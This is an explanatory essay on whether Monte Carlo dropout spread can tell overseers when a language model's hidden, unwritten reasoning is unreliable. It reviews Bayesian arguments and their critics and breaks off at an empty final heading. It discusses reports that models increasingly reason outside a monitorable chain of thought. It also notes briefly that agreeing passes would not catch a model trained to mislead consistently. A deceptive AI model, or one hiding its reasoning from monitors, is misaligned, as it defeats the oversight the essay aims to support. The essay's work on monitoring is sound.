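# Can weight-noise sampling tell overseers when a model's hidden reasoning is unreliable?

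## What is being measured, and the decision it must serve

Weight-noise sampling estimates how uncertain a neural network is about a particular answer. An operator runs the network several times on the same input, randomly altering its weights before each run, and compares the outputs. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The operator treats the answer as stable if the outputs barely change and as doubtful if they vary widely. The best-known version, Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), comes from Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016).

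The number has to help an overseer, perhaps an engineer or a clinician, decide whether to accept a language model's answer or send it to a human expert. The overseer cannot read the reasoning behind the answer because the model wrote none down. Accepting a wrong answer can cause harm. Referring a right one wastes the expert's time, and an overseer who refers too many gets no benefit from the model. Gal and Ghahramani suggested passing uncertain inputs to a human, and mentioned a post office that sorts letters by zip code and a nuclear power plant. A postal clerk can read a smudged zip code in a second or two, but an expert who gets an answer without any working has to solve the whole problem again, so needless referrals waste far more time.

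Weight-noise sampling examines only a model's outputs, so overseers can use it without a readable account of how the model reached them. But it requires access to the weights, which customers using a closed model over the internet normally don't have. The method is therefore mainly for developers, evaluators working with them, and anyone running an open model.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run of computation from input to output through a stack of layers. Each layer turns lists of numbers, called hidden vectors, into new ones. Models solve harder problems when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and overseers now use those steps as evidence of what a model is doing. Hidden reasoning is computation that leads to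 an answer but does not appear as readable text.

Every language model does some of its reasoning inside its ordinary forward passes. If a model gives the right answer to a competition problem in its first few tokens, its layers worked out the answer, and the transcript doesn't show how.

A latent reasoning model goes further, because its developers trained it to reason through a chain of hidden vectors instead of written tokens. You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, describe the mechanism. The model takes the last hidden vector of one step and, without converting it into a word, feeds it back in as material for the next:

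$$h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_{1:t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $h_{1:t}$ the chain of vectors so far, and $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. A special marker ends the chain, and the model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Two of the models in the study, COCONUT and CODI, always use six vectors and run on GPT-2, a network with 124 million weights. The largest model You and colleagues tried has about 4 billion weights.

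These are small models, built for research. The current worry about oversight concerns large commercial models and the reasoning they do inside their ordinary forward passes. In September 2026 TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published measurements in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and in the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, says that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while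 the earlier models in the test solved only problems that would take about six. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if they were off by a good deal.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, meaning the model before the later stages of training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers try to lower it, which also improves unwritten reasoning. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. Wang and colleagues treat unwritten problem-solving as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through the chain of thought to get harder as models grow more capable. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing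 perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends its hidden vectors through the same layers more than once. If the report is right, the difference between an ordinary model and a latent reasoning model is already smaller than the two definitions suggest.

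A solution may well be correct even if the model doesn't write out its steps. But the overseer can't check those steps, and so needs another signal to judge whether the solution is reliable.

### Where the randomness goes in

Dropout began as a training technique that sets the values of randomly chosen units in the network to zero at each training step. This keeps the output from depending too heavily on any one unit and reduces overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Engineers ordinarily turn dropout off once training ends and scale the weights to compensate, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on.

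A unit with value zero contributes nothing to the next layer, exactly as if all the weights leading out of it were zero. In their notation the weight matrix of a layer becomes

$$W = M \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $M$ holds the trained weights and each $z_j$ is a separate random draw that keeps or removes one column. This is why dropout on units counts as noise in the weights. One run of the network with one such draw is a stochastic forward pass. The operator makes $T$ of them, averages the outputs to get a prediction, and takes the differences between them as a measure of uncertainty. In what follows, "spread" means the size of those differences, whatever formula the operator uses for it. A network that already had dropout in training needs no alteration. The passes can also run side by side, as Gal and Ghahramani point out, so the overseer need not wait longer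 for an answer, although ten passes still take about ten times the computation of one.

Gal and Ghahramani argue that the probabilities a classifier already gives for its answers are not enough, because they come from a single setting of the weights. In their illustration, a network learns to separate two classes using data from a narrow range, then receives a point far outside it. The fitted curve, extended to that point, assigns it to one class with probability 1. Many other curves would have fitted the data about as well, but their predictions differ that far from the data.

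Randomness can enter a language model at other places, and it is easy to confuse the results. You and colleagues compare dropout with Gaussian noise on the hidden vectors. Under dropout the weights change from one run to the next, from $\theta$ to $\theta^{(n)}$ in run $n$, and the chain of vectors unfolds under the altered network. With Gaussian noise the weights stay as they were, and the program adds a fresh random vector to the hidden vector at each step:

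$$h_t^{*} = h_t + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This is noise in the activations, the values that pass through the network, and it does not change the network's weights.

The familiar way to get varied answers from a chatbot is to sample tokens at a temperature, which changes neither the weights nor the activations within a forward pass. The network computes a score for every candidate token. The program then divides the scores by a number called the temperature, turns them into probabilities, and draws a token at random. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens are drawn more often. Repeated draws therefore show the variety in one network's output distribution, but they don't directly show what a slightly different network would have answered. Temperature sampling also can't vary a chain of hidden vectors because, as You and colleagues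 note, those steps have no probability distribution to draw from. The only way to vary a latent reasoning model's hidden reasoning between tries is to add some form of noise.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a formula to separate them

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the task itself, as with the toss of a fair coin, and remains however much data the model has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Total uncertainty is the two together.

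The usual way of putting numbers on them uses entropy. For a set of probabilities $p$ over possible answers, the entropy is

$$H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one answer has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum when all answers are equally likely, which for two answers gives $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Suppose that $M$ stochastic passes yield the distributions $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar p$. Then

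$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. In practice, one computes it by subtracting the average of the entropies from the entropy of the average. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a recent survey, gives this as the standard decomposition for uses such as deciding when a model should abstain.

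*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) justifies the middle term's label by arguing that once a single model is fixed, there is no doubt about which model is right, so any entropy left in its prediction must come from the task. Because nobody knows the right model, the term averages this entropy over the candidates. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains the last term, mutual information, as how much learning the true weights would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the answer. If every plausible setting of the weights gives the same prediction, learning the true one would not reduce that uncertainty, so the term is zero.

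Two passes and two possible answers, A and B, are enough to show how the formula behaves. All the entropies are in nats.

| Probabilities of A / B in the two passes | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 and 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 and 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 and 0.9 / 0.1, where B is correct | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

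When the two passes contradict each other, each is fairly confident, with an entropy of only 0.325, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.693. The difference, 0.368, is the mutual information, which measures how much the passes disagree. When both passes are at 0.5/0.5, the average and its entropy are the same as before, but the mutual information is zero. An overseer can tell these cases apart from the mutual information, but not from the averaged prediction alone.

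Mutual information is not necessarily the right score for deciding which answers to refer to a human. If every pass is split evenly between two candidate answers, the mutual information is zero, but an overseer who accepted an answer on that basis would be wrong half the time. Total entropy would have flagged the answer for referral. The formula also classes all of this uncertainty as aleatoric, which is misleading for an arithmetic problem. Such a problem has one correct answer and no noise in it, so the even split can only reflect what the model has failed to work out.

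The bottom row is more troubling because no choice of formula helps. Both passes favour A with probability 0.9, and A is wrong, but every quantity in the row would be the same if A were right. Passes will agree on a wrong answer if nearly every disturbed version of the network makes the same mistake, perhaps because the mistake was in its training data. They will also agree if training has left the model with a consistent tendency to mislead. Disagreement between passes is evidence of instability, but experiments are needed to find out whether instability goes together with error in a given model on a given kind of question.

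Some practitioners use a simpler measure of spread, the variance of each answer's probability across the passes. This variance is 0.16 for the contradictory passes in the table and zero in the other two rows. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, call the practice somewhat ad hoc but show that it works fairly well because the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information is the variance multiplied by a constant. So the choice between variance and mutual information matters less than the choice between either of them and total entropy.

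This calculation is harder for language models, because an answer may run to many tokens and nobody can list every possible answer with its probability. An operator can count final answers instead. If seven passes out of ten end in one number and three in another, the entropy of the counts is 0.611 nats. But a single answer has no entropy of its own, so all 0.611 nats count as disagreement between passes, and the operator can no longer separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Sampling tokens at a nonzero temperature adds disagreement that doesn't come from the weights. Two passes that each give two answers a probability of 0.5 will return different answers half the time, even if their weights are identical. Always taking the most likely token removes that source of chance, but when the probabilities are nearly even, a tiny change in the weights can still flip the answer.

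Wimmer, Sale et al. (2022) criticize the decomposition in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They report incoherencies in both measures and question whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total. Kirsch defends mutual information, provided that the training procedure responds to new data roughly as Bayesian statistics prescribes. Dropout adds another difficulty, because the operator can enlarge or shrink the spread by changing the dropout rate, and statisticians disagree about what the resulting number means. You et al., for example, present dropout as capturing epistemic uncertainty and Gaussian noise as simulating aleatoric uncertainty. But they set the strength of both to the values that solved the most problems in 64 attempts, so the noise need not match any ambiguity in the question.

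### What it would mean to trust the score

An overseer can use the spread without settling that dispute, as long as it works for the overseer's purpose. But working for one purpose doesn't guarantee that it will work for another.

The least demanding requirement is ranking, meaning that wrong answers should tend to get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.368 and 0, and three right ones have scores of 0.2, 0.05 and 0. Of the six possible pairs, the wrong answer at 0.368 has the higher score in all three of its pairs, while the wrong answer at 0 has the lower score in two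 and ties in one. The AUROC is therefore 3.5 out of 6, or about 0.58, which doesn't show that one error ranked above every right answer and the other ranked above none.

A harder job is to give correct probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten are right. To measure calibration error, evaluators commonly sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to its size:

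$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. If a model gives 100 answers a probability of 0.9 and 70 of them are right, that bin has a gap of 0.2. The bottom row of the table, where both passes gave 0.9 to the wrong answer, is compatible with good calibration if nine similar answers were right. A spread of 0.368 nats can be converted into a probability of error only after someone has checked, on questions with known answers, how often the model errs at that level of spread.

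A score can rank answers well without being calibrated, and vice versa. Halving every confidence from a calibrated model ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences don't help the overseer choose which answers to refer. Kirsch reports a case where a score's level changed but its ranking held. Among small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, mutual information between separately trained networks fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed stable. Yet the AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data, rose slightly. A cut-off in nats carried over from the narrow networks to the wide ones would have flagged fewer of the clothing pictures, even though the ranking was no worse.

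Either property affects the overseer through coverage, the share of cases that the model answers itself instead of abstaining or referring them to a human. (You and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ attempts is right, generally known as pass@N. That measure counts a problem as solved even if only one attempt in 64 succeeds, so it is of little use to an overseer who has to act on a single answer.) Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the overseer refers the 200 with the largest spread. Coverage is 80%. If 60 of the wrong answers are among those referred, 40 remain in the 800 accepted, an error rate of 5%, compared with 10% if the overseer had picked the 200 at random. Whether 5% is good enough, and where the threshold should be, depend on how much harm an error does. But if all the passes agreed on each of the remaining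 40 wrong answers, those answers have the smallest spread, and the overseer would catch them only by referring nearly every case.

The hardest requirement is that both the ranking and the probabilities stay accurate when the inputs change. An evaluator measures AUROC and calibration on one set of questions, but the overseer then meets questions that are longer, come from another field or are worded differently, a change called distribution shift. Researchers hope that, as in Gal and Ghahramani's illustration, the passes will diverge when an input is far from anything in the training data, so that the score rises when the model is most likely to be wrong. Many experiments test this by measuring how well the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, as in Kirsch's comparison of digits with clothing, and also report the result as an AUROC. For a digit classifier, this amounts to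 testing whether the score finds errors, because the classifier cannot label a shirt correctly. But a language model may answer an unfamiliar question correctly and get a familiar one wrong, so a high AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs does not show how well the score finds errors.

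## Whether the spread can be read as a Bayesian probability

In Bayesian statistics, a modeller starts with a prior, a probability distribution over a network's possible weights before any data come in. The training data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. If each stochastic pass used weights drawn from the posterior, the average of the predictions would be the probability implied by the prior and the data, and their mutual information would be epistemic uncertainty in the strict sense. If the weights come from some other distribution, the spread only measures how the network reacts to noise, and the overseer needs tests to find out how informative it is.

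Gal and Ghahramani argue that ordinary dropout training already approximates the posterior. Their critics mostly accept the algebra but dispute how good the approximation is.

### From dropout training to a distribution over weights

Write $\omega$ for all the weights of a network and $D$ for its training data. Then

$$P(\omega \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \omega)\,P(\omega)}{P(D)}, \qquad P(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int P(y^* \mid x^*, \omega)\,P(\omega \mid D)\,d\omega$$

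The equation on the left is Bayes' rule. The one on the right gives the prediction for a new input $x^*$ by averaging over every setting of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute these exactly for a network of useful size, because $P(D)$ is an integral over all the weights, and there may be millions of them.

Variational inference is a standard way round the problem. The modeller picks a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ with some adjustable parameters and tunes them until $q$ is as close to the posterior as it can get. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they part. It splits up conveniently:

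$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, P(\omega \mid D)\bigr) = \underbrace{-\int q(\omega)\log P(D \mid \omega)\,d\omega}_{\text{fit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, P(\omega)\bigr)}_{\text{prior}} \;+\; \log P(D)$$

The last part doesn't depend on $q$, so the modeller can ignore it. The remaining terms trade off fitting the data against staying near the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani choose the distribution that dropout defines for $q$, which keeps each column of a layer's matrix $M$ with probability $p$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Training can adjust $M$ but not the pattern of variation around it.

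Computing the fit term exactly would require averaging the loss on each of the $N$ training examples over every possible pattern of dropped units. Gal and Ghahramani instead estimate it using one random pattern per example, which gives the exact value on average. Ordinary dropout training already computes this estimate.

For the prior they take a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with variance $1/l^2$. The user picks $l$, the length-scale, and a larger value favours smoother functions. The prior term then comes to roughly $\tfrac{p l^2}{2}\lVert M \rVert^2$ plus parts that don't involve $M$. This is a penalty on large weights, which engineers have long used under the name of weight decay. Dividing everything by $\tau N$, where $\tau$ is the precision (one over the variance of the noise in the data), gives

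$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(y_n, \hat y_n) \;+\; \frac{p\,l^2}{2\tau N}\lVert M \rVert^2$$

Here $E$ is the ordinary training loss, such as squared error. Dropout training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ minimises exactly this quantity if $\lambda = p l^2 / (2\tau N)$.

When the answer is a number, the theory also supplies a variance for the prediction. With $\hat y_t$ for the output of pass $t$ out of $T$,

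$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t^2 - \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat y_t\Bigr)^2, \qquad \tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

The total variance is the noise in the data, $1/\tau$, plus the variance across the passes. If $\tau$ is 4 and three passes give 9, 10 and 11, the total is 0.25 + 0.67, or 0.92. For classification, Gal and Ghahramani set $\tau$ to 1, and the operator averages the class probabilities instead.

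The original proof uses deep Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Gal and Ghahramani's *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference* gives a shorter proof for an ordinary network with a prior on its weights, and derives the same objective.

One step in the argument is delicate, because the KL divergence between dropout's distribution and the prior is infinite. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite set of points, while a continuous Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any single point. In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. The prior term then contains a part that grows without limit as the width shrinks, but they drop it because it is constant for any fixed width. They suggest thinking of the width as the smallest number the computer can tell from zero.

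Even if that step is granted, the result establishes what dropout training minimises but not how small the minimum is. If no dropout distribution closely resembles the posterior, even the best one can be far from it.

### Ten observations or ten million

Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, disputed this step of the argument in a 2016 note. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) corrected a small error in the note's derivation but kept its conclusion. The paper's example is a very simple network, with $K$ units feeding a single output, that only has to estimate the average of some numbers.

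By symmetry every unit gets the same weight $w$. The output is $w$ times the number of units that survive dropout, so its mean is $wKp$ and its variance $w^2Kp(1-p)$. If $\bar y$ is the average of the data, training with squared error minimises

$$(\bar y - wKp)^2 + w^2Kp(1-p)$$

apart from a constant that reflects how scattered the data are. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\bar y}{Kp - p + 1}$$

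Suppose the average is 10, the network has 100 units and the keep probability is 0.8. Then $w$ is 10/80.2, or about 0.125, the mean output is 9.98 and the standard deviation is about 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the number of observations, so the standard deviation is the same after ten observations as after ten million. A posterior for the mean narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it would become a thousand times narrower over that range.

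The scatter of the data doesn't affect the spread either. A hundred readings all close to 10 give the same spread as a hundred readings scattered between –90 and 110, if both sets average 10. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is always $\sqrt{(1-p)/(Kp)}$, which depends only on the width and dropout rate that the engineer chose before any data arrived. The ratio is 5% here and would be 0.5% with 10,000 units instead of 100.

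Osband and colleagues prove a more general version as a lemma, which covers any architecture, any loss, and any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1. The lemma assumes that training reaches the minimum of the average loss over the dataset plus a regulariser, a penalty that depends only on the weights. Copying the whole dataset any number of times then leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, because it doesn't change the average loss. They admit that the lemma is somewhat contrived, but they also trained a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units on growing amounts of data, and its dropout spread did not narrow. An ensemble trained on random resamplings of the same data behaved much more sensibly.

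### Replies that bring the data back in

Gal and Ghahramani's derivation contains an answer to the lemma. It sets the strength of weight decay to $\lambda = p l^2/(2\tau N)$, where $\tau$ is the precision and $N$ is the number of examples, so $\lambda$ must fall as the data grow if $\tau$ is to stay the same. With $p = 0.8$, $l = 1$, 1,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the formula gives a precision of 4. With 2,000 examples and the same $\lambda$, it gives 2, as if the data had become twice as noisy. Duplicating the dataset should therefore halve the weight decay, and the lemma's conditions then no longer hold.

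The correction doesn't fix the one-layer example. Weight decay adds $l^2/(\tau N)$ to the denominator of the formula for $w$. This term shrinks as $N$ grows, so the weights get slightly larger, which increases the spread. The table shows the results when the observations' standard deviation and the length-scale are both 1.

| Observations | Standard deviation of dropout output, no weight decay | The same, weight decay scaled to the data | Standard deviation of the posterior for the mean |
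|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4988 | 0.4981 | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | 0.4988 | 0.4988 | 0.032 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.4988 | 0.4988 | 0.0003 |

With the correct scaling the network does respond to the amount of data, but its spread moves a very little in the wrong direction.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, concede the underlying point. If the dropout rate is fixed, they explain, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and it can't shrink them far without ceasing to fit the data. They call this a degeneracy. Their remedy is to let training adjust the rate as well. The prior term then includes a part that earlier work could leave out as a constant:

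$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\lVert M \rVert^2 - K\,H(p)\Bigr), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is largest at 0.5, so this part pushes the dropout rate up towards a half, while fitting the data well pushes it down. Because the prior term is divided by $N$, fit counts for more as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the rate should go to zero. Gradient training can't adjust a random draw that is either 0 or 1, so Gal and colleagues replace it with a continuous value that is usually close to one or the other.

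The test used data from a straight line, $y = 2x + 8$, with added noise of standard deviation 1. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the datasets ranged from 10 to 10,000 points. As the data grew, the spread fell and the separate estimate of the noise approached its true value of 1. The learned dropout rate fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4.

So a spread from dropout can depend on the amount of data, but it may not shrink at the right speed. A thousand times more data should narrow a posterior about 32-fold, whereas cutting the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.3 in Osband's one-layer network would narrow the spread by only about a third. That comparison is rough, because the spread can shrink in other ways in deeper networks. But Osband and colleagues, who knew of the method, point out that it doesn't guarantee how fast the spread shrinks or how close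 it gets to exact inference.

There is also some evidence that ordinary training compensates for the engineer's choice of dropout rate. In *Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Gal trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The lower rate gave a smaller spread early in training, but he could hardly tell the two spreads apart once the networks had converged. The one-layer formula predicts that the higher rate's spread would be 1.5 times as large, so the one-layer example exaggerates how tightly the rate controls the spread in a deeper network.

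All of these adjustments happen during training, so they don't help an operator who turns on dropout in a finished model at a rate of their own choosing.

### A finite set of networks

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) compared dropout with the exact posterior on a curve-fitting problem small enough for a formula to give that posterior. They fitted a sum of ten bumps with fixed positions and unknown heights. They drew the true heights from a standard Gaussian distribution and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the observations.

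Dropout can keep or remove each of the ten heights, so its distribution consists of 1,024 ($2^{10}$) possible curves. The true curve was not among them, so it had zero probability, and the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite. The divergence was between 0.8 and 4.2 for five approximations built from Gaussian distributions.

An infinite result on this test doesn't distinguish a useful finite set of points from a useless one, because any finite set fails the test against a continuous posterior. A single trained network failed it in the same comparison, and a deep ensemble would too, regardless of how well it performs in practice.

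Le Folgoc and colleagues make a more damaging observation, that the points all come from one set of fitted weights with some of the weights replaced by zero. If the data leave the height of a bump uncertain between 2 and 3, the posterior would spread over that range, but dropout can offer only the fitted value, perhaps 2.5, and 0. The differences between passes then reflect what happens when part of the network is missing, which need not be related to the values the data leave open. Gal's thesis gives a stark example. If a network takes a single number as input and dropout removes that input half the time, half of the sampled functions are zero everywhere. Gal doubted that anyone would believe in such a posterior and turned dropout off for the first layer. When Gal and colleagues later let training choose the dropout rates on a set of standard regression problems, the rate for the input layer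 fell to essentially zero every time.

Le Folgoc and colleagues instead read dropout as a change to the prior. Each weight has a switch, which the modeller assumes in advance is on with probability $p$. Training finds a single best value for each weight, but the data never update the switch probabilities. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) had already given an exact version of this idea, in which random multiplication turns a Gaussian prior on the weights into a mixture of Gaussians of different widths. Both readings explain dropout's success in preventing overfitting, since such a prior favours networks that can do without some of their parts. They also make the spread look less like knowledge gained from the data, because the randomness in each pass comes from an assumption that nobody has checked against the data.

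A related objection sometimes quoted against MC dropout concerns a different method, variational Gaussian dropout. That method multiplies values in the network by Gaussian noise and learns the strength of the noise, using a log-uniform prior on the weights. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, 2017) shows that this prior does not in general lead to a proper posterior. The prior's density is proportional to $1/|w|$, so the area under it near zero is infinite. Data seldom rule out a weight of exactly zero, so the area usually remains infinite after multiplying by the likelihood, and no rescaling can make the probabilities add up to 1. There is then no posterior, which makes an approximation to it meaningless. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation of MC dropout uses a Gaussian prior, which doesn't have this defect.

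Infinite divergence does affect ordinary dropout, and *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) addresses the problem. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original argument that this paper criticises. The paper proposes another measure, the quasi-KL divergence, for cases where the approximating distribution is confined to a lower-dimensional set than the posterior. Existing justifications for dropping the infinite constant, such as widening the points slightly or treating the weights as discrete, lead to this measure in the limit. Dropout training therefore has a well-defined objective, but not the usual one. A distribution that scores well on the new measure may differ from the posterior in ways the standard KL divergence would have penalised.

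### Whether a ranking needs a posterior

Many users of MC dropout don't mind where the spread comes from, as long as it picks out doubtful answers. Farquhar (2022) defends this attitude on theoretical grounds in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*. The classic arguments that only Bayesian reasoning is rational apply to exact inference, which nobody can carry out in a large network. By those arguments, every approximation is irrational, so they can't help anyone choose between approximations. Farquhar proposes instead judging an approximation by how well it serves a particular decision.

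The argument suits an overseer who has to decide which answers to refer, because a spread that is ten times too large everywhere still ranks them correctly. Osband and colleagues were concerned with an agent that learns by trial and error and has to know when it has tried enough. In their example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options by sampling from its dropout distribution, and one option gives a reward slightly more often. Because the spread never shrinks to zero, the agent keeps a fixed chance of picking the worse option, and its losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The overseer of a finished model doesn't have this problem, because the training set no longer changes and only the differences between answers matter.

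However, the defence works only if the error in the spread is about the same for every input. The one-layer network gives reason to doubt this. Its spread is always 5% of its output, so if an engineer used such networks to estimate several quantities, ranking the estimates by spread would rank them by size.

Gal and Ghahramani's best practical evidence, which Gal reports in his thesis chapter, comes from ten standard regression datasets on subjects such as house prices and the strength of concrete. They measured predictive log-likelihood, which is higher when a method gives high probability to the true values. Dropout beat two rival approximations on every dataset, although a much slower method that samples from the posterior did better on average when other researchers repeated the tests. But the score depends on the whole predictive variance, including the noise term $\tau^{-1}$, and Gal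 tuned the precision to maximise the score on held-out data. On the Boston house prices, dropout scored –2.46, against –2.57 and –2.90 for its rivals. The same network without dropout, and so without any spread, scored –2.59. Dropout therefore helped a little, but most of its lead over the weaker rival did not come from disagreement between passes.

A more direct test is to leave a gap in the training data and see whether the spread widens there. It should widen, because many different curves can cross the gap and still fit the points on either side. Foong (2019), in *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proves that dropout can't both fit separated clusters of data confidently and become more uncertain between them. The proof concerns networks with one hidden layer, and depth may help. Farquhar tested a different approximation, with independent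 Gaussian weights, and found little extra uncertainty between clusters with one layer and a good deal with three, though still less than sampling from the posterior gave. In his chapter, Gal tested dropout itself by removing segments from a record of the sun's brightness and training a five-layer network on the rest. The spread widened over the missing segments, but Gal judged it considerably too small compared with that of a Gaussian process, and warned of the dangers of relying on such estimates.

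Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) repeated the test under controlled conditions in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They generated data from a known curve, a sine wave added to a parabola, for inputs between –1.3 and 1.3, excluding those between –0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 15%. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network with weights sampled from the posterior by a slow but accurate method.

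The Gaussian process and the sampled network both gave intervals that were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout intervals were almost the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the noise to 0.2, the dropout intervals grew across the whole range. The spread is supposed to measure missing knowledge, but it grew with noise in the data and barely changed where data were missing. A second experiment with two inputs gave the same pattern. The dropout network's errors were large inside a hole in the data, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere.

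Retraining from different random seeds changed the fitted curve, but each network's spread was as flat as before. Combining the passes from several seeds gave a profile much more like the Gaussian process, because separately trained networks disagree most where there are no data to constrain them. The resemblance was closer still when the networks were trained without dropout. The improvement therefore came from training several networks, which takes several times as much computation, and dropout, if anything, reduced it.

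The experiment is limited because the networks were tiny, Djupskås and colleagues report only one dropout rate, and they used the same weight decay for 15 points as for 150, which is inconsistent with Gal and Ghahramani's theory. They say that rejecting the method outright would take further experiments. The spread of Gal's larger network did widen over the missing segments, so dropout doesn't always produce a flat profile. Still, a defence based on ranking requires the spread to have the right shape, and dropout failed to produce it on a problem where the right shape is easy to see.

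### What each side has established

Gal and Ghahramani have shown that dropout training with properly scaled weight decay fits a distribution over weights, and that its objective has a Bayesian form. Later work on quasi-KL divergence repairs the weakest step in their argument. This gives some reason to expect the spread to be informative, and the regression results suggest that it is to some degree. But these results don't make the spread a posterior probability, because nobody has shown that the fitted distribution is close to the posterior in networks of practical size.

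The critics have shown that the spread can be very inaccurate as a Bayesian probability. With a fixed dropout rate, the width of the distribution may depend more on the engineer's settings than on the evidence, and even learning the rate does not guarantee the right width. But the critics have not shown that ranking by spread fails. The closest evidence is the flat profile that Djupskås and colleagues found, but they were predicting points on a curve, which is a different task from finding a language model's wrong answers.

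An overseer can't use the dropout theorem to settle whether the spread is a Bayesian probability. If the developer trained the model without dropout and the operator adds the noise afterwards, even the part that Gal and Ghahramani proved doesn't apply, because training never fitted the weights to that noise.

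## How to add noise to a language model's weights

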